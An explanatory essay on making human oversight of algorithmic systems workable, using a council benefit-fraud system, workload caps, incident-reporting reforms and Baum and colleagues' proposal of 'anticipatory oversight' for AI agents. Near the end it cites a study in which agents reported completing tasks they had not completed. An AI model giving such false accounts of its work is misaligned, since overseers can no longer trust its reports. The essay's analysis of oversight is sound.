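Regulators can cap a reviewer's workload. Under US federal rules, a laboratory technician may examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, a limit that followed reports of overworked staff missing cancers. Some laboratories now use software that directs technicians to suspicious parts of a slide, and the American Society of Cytopathology has recommended that technicians using it average no more than 70 slides a day. In EU airports, screeners should not normally view X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch.

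The strongest evidence that a cap can help comes from nursing. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland limited the number of patients per nurse in some public hospitals. McHugh and colleagues (2021) found that patients' odds of dying within 30 days then fell in those hospitals but not in the comparison group. They also estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost. Nurses do far more than check a machine's output, so a council cannot expect the same return. If it capped the caseworker at 30 flags a day, it would have to hire more people, accept fewer flags or let a backlog grow.

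It is easy to give a supervisor the power to stop a system without permission when stopping it is safe. If benefit payments continue while the fraud system is off, a mistaken pause only delays some checks. Stopping software that controls traffic signals could cause an accident, so its provider would first have to build a safe way to stop it.

Managers can undermine a supervisor's formal power to intervene. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Employment advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The council could make such pressure more visible by letting the caseworker pause the system on their own and requiring a manager to give written reasons for restarting it.

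The caseworker also needs access to the system's logs, a list of its known faults and the results of appeals. The caseworker could then see, for instance, that the number of flags doubled after an update or that people who had changed their names kept winning their appeals. The AI Act does not expressly entitle the caseworker to read the logs the council must keep. The vendor may fear that fraudsters will learn about the faults, but a confidentiality agreement could partly address this concern. The council would have to pay for the time staff spend reading these records.

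Caseworkers could be given a right to refuse oversight work when they lack the time or training for it. Aviation has a similar rule, under which American airlines must not let pilots fly if they report being too tired to do so safely. But if a caseworker refuses, the manager might hand the same 400 flags to a more compliant colleague, so a refusal should also trigger a pause or a smaller workload. Either could disrupt the service, and some employees might use the right to avoid unwelcome work.

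An indemnity is an employer's promise to pay any claims that arise from an employee's work. Britain's National Health Service covers its staff in this way for negligence claims, but not for proceedings before their professional regulator. The benefits caseworker is more likely to be fired than to lose a lawsuit, so would gain more from a promise that the council will not discipline staff for errors in files they had no time to read. The promise should not protect staff who had time to read the files but didn't, since accountability made the students in the flight experiments more careful.

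Finally, people report more problems when they do not expect to be punished for it. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year under the new rules. Reported cases of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, probably because controllers had not reported some of them before. The reform uncovered problems, but these figures do not show that it made flying safer. Such a scheme also lets some careless acts go unpunished, and somebody has to read the reports and fix the problems they reveal.

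### Setting rules before an agent acts

Someone who supervises an AI agent needs more than a smaller caseload, because they may not be able to see the harm by checking single steps. Baum and colleagues propose setting rules in advance, which they call "anticipatory oversight". The rules form a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content.

| Part of the agenda | What the council might write for a benefits agent |
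|---|---|
| Purposes | Find overpayments without interrupting correct payments |
| Limits on authority | Read benefit and tax records, but never suspend a payment |
| Considerations to weigh | People often change their surname when they marry |
| Conditions for asking a person | Stop and ask when two official records conflict |

The agent then works within these rules, and the person inspects the results for patterns and improves the rules for the next round. The research leader's agent from the earlier example might also forward an unpublished manuscript several times, each time for a sensible reason. The leader can see that confidential work is circulating widely only by looking at these messages together, and can then write a stricter rule. At the council, an inspection might show that most of the agent's letters go to recently married women.

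Written rules only work if the software follows them. Baum and colleagues want providers to build systems that can take in rules with their reasons and exceptions, keep records that a person can compare with the rules, and apply changes promptly. The council is at fault if it writes careless rules or skips the inspections, while the provider is responsible if the agent breaks sound rules.

The paper also warns of an illusion of control, in which agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions can satisfy an auditor without changing what the agent does. The proposed safeguards make this easier to detect but do not prevent it. Anticipatory oversight also requires regular attention, and Baum and colleagues expect an unsupported person to fail at it even when the technology is sound. A council could therefore just move an impossible job from the caseworker to a manager.

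The proposal is philosophical, and the paper does not test it in a workplace. The proposal covers a single person who delegates to an agent and, according to the paper, needs further work before it can apply to an institution. The paper also leaves open whether writing an agenda could count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act, which might turn a deployer into a provider.

They doubt that present systems meet their technical conditions. They cite a study in which agents reported completing tasks they had not completed. An inspector who relied on the agents' reports would miss this. This is another reason to keep the council's agent out of the payment system, regardless of the rules.

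### A workable job at the council

The fraud-scoring system is simpler than an agent, and the council could make the supervisor's job workable. Suppose the vendor raises the threshold so that the system flags only the 60 highest-scoring claims a day. The council hires a second caseworker, and each reviews 30 flags, spending 12 minutes on each one. The screen shows the claim and the tax record before the score. Either caseworker can reject a flag, ask for more time or pause the system, and no benefit stops until a caseworker confirms the flag.

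Under that last rule, if one caseworker falls ill, 30 flags wait and the claimants keep their money. Staff shortages now cost the council money instead of harming claimants, and the council is the one that can hire more staff.

The second caseworker costs €180 a day, or €39,600 over a year of 220 working days. Even then, the 60 reviews fill both caseworkers' six hours. To leave time for training, logs and planted test files, the council would need a third person or a threshold that produces about 50 flags.

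The larger drawback is missed fraud, and how much is missed depends on how often the original 400 flags were right. The table compares the two error rates from the earlier examples, assuming that reviewers catch 80% of wrong flags and never reject a correct one. In the first case, the error rate stays at 5% after the change. In the second, the 60 highest scores include 40 real frauds.

| Number per day | If 5% of the 400 flags were wrong | If 77% were wrong |
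|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants who lost payments before the change | 18.8 | About 289 |
| Honest claimants who lose payments after it | 0.6 | 4 |
| Frauds that the system no longer flags | 323 | 52 |

In the first case, the council would miss 85% of the fraud it used to find. It would do better to keep the old threshold and hire enough people to review every flag. Reviewing the other 340 flags would cost €2,040 a day, or about €6 for each additional fraud, and about three more honest claimants would lose their payments.

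In the second case, spending the same €2,040 would uncover only 52 frauds, at about €39 each, and another 58 honest people would lose their payments. The higher threshold is much easier to defend in that case. To choose between the two designs, the council needs to know how many flags are wrong, so it has another reason to demand that figure from the vendor or measure it before buying.

### Signs that the role is nominal

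A council could adopt the new design on paper without changing the job in practice, but its records would probably show this. The caseworkers might approve files faster than anyone could read them, or a manager might routinely reverse their rejections. Their warnings might go unanswered, and perhaps nobody could name the person allowed to stop the system.

Performance targets can be another sign. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax and benefit data and sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, their targets rewarded the number of notices over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review.

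The best-known warning sign is a supervisor who almost never overrides the system. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises questions about whether the officers were using their own judgement.

A low override rate alone proves nothing, however, because it depends on how often the system is wrong. If 5% of flags are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 5%. If the vendor improves the system so that only 1% are wrong, the same reviewer overrides 1%.

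A careless reviewer can also have the same override rate as a perfect one. Suppose three of the day's 60 flags are wrong. One reviewer studies all 60 and rejects those three, while another rejects three at random. Both override 5% of the flags, but the second will catch a wrong one only about once a week.

Demanding more overrides could make decisions worse. Green cites evidence that people's overrides tend to have this effect, even though official guidance sometimes treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human involvement is not real. He argues that an agency that trusts an algorithm only when staff override it often should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

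*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends considering override rates together with the reasons for each rejection, the time spent on reviews and a close reading of individual cases. It also warns against judging an appeals process by the number of complaints, because people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences.

Each month, the council could ask someone who took no part in the original decisions to re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected flags. If that person finds a wrong approval, the council would then check what was on the caseworker's screen and how long the caseworker had to read it.
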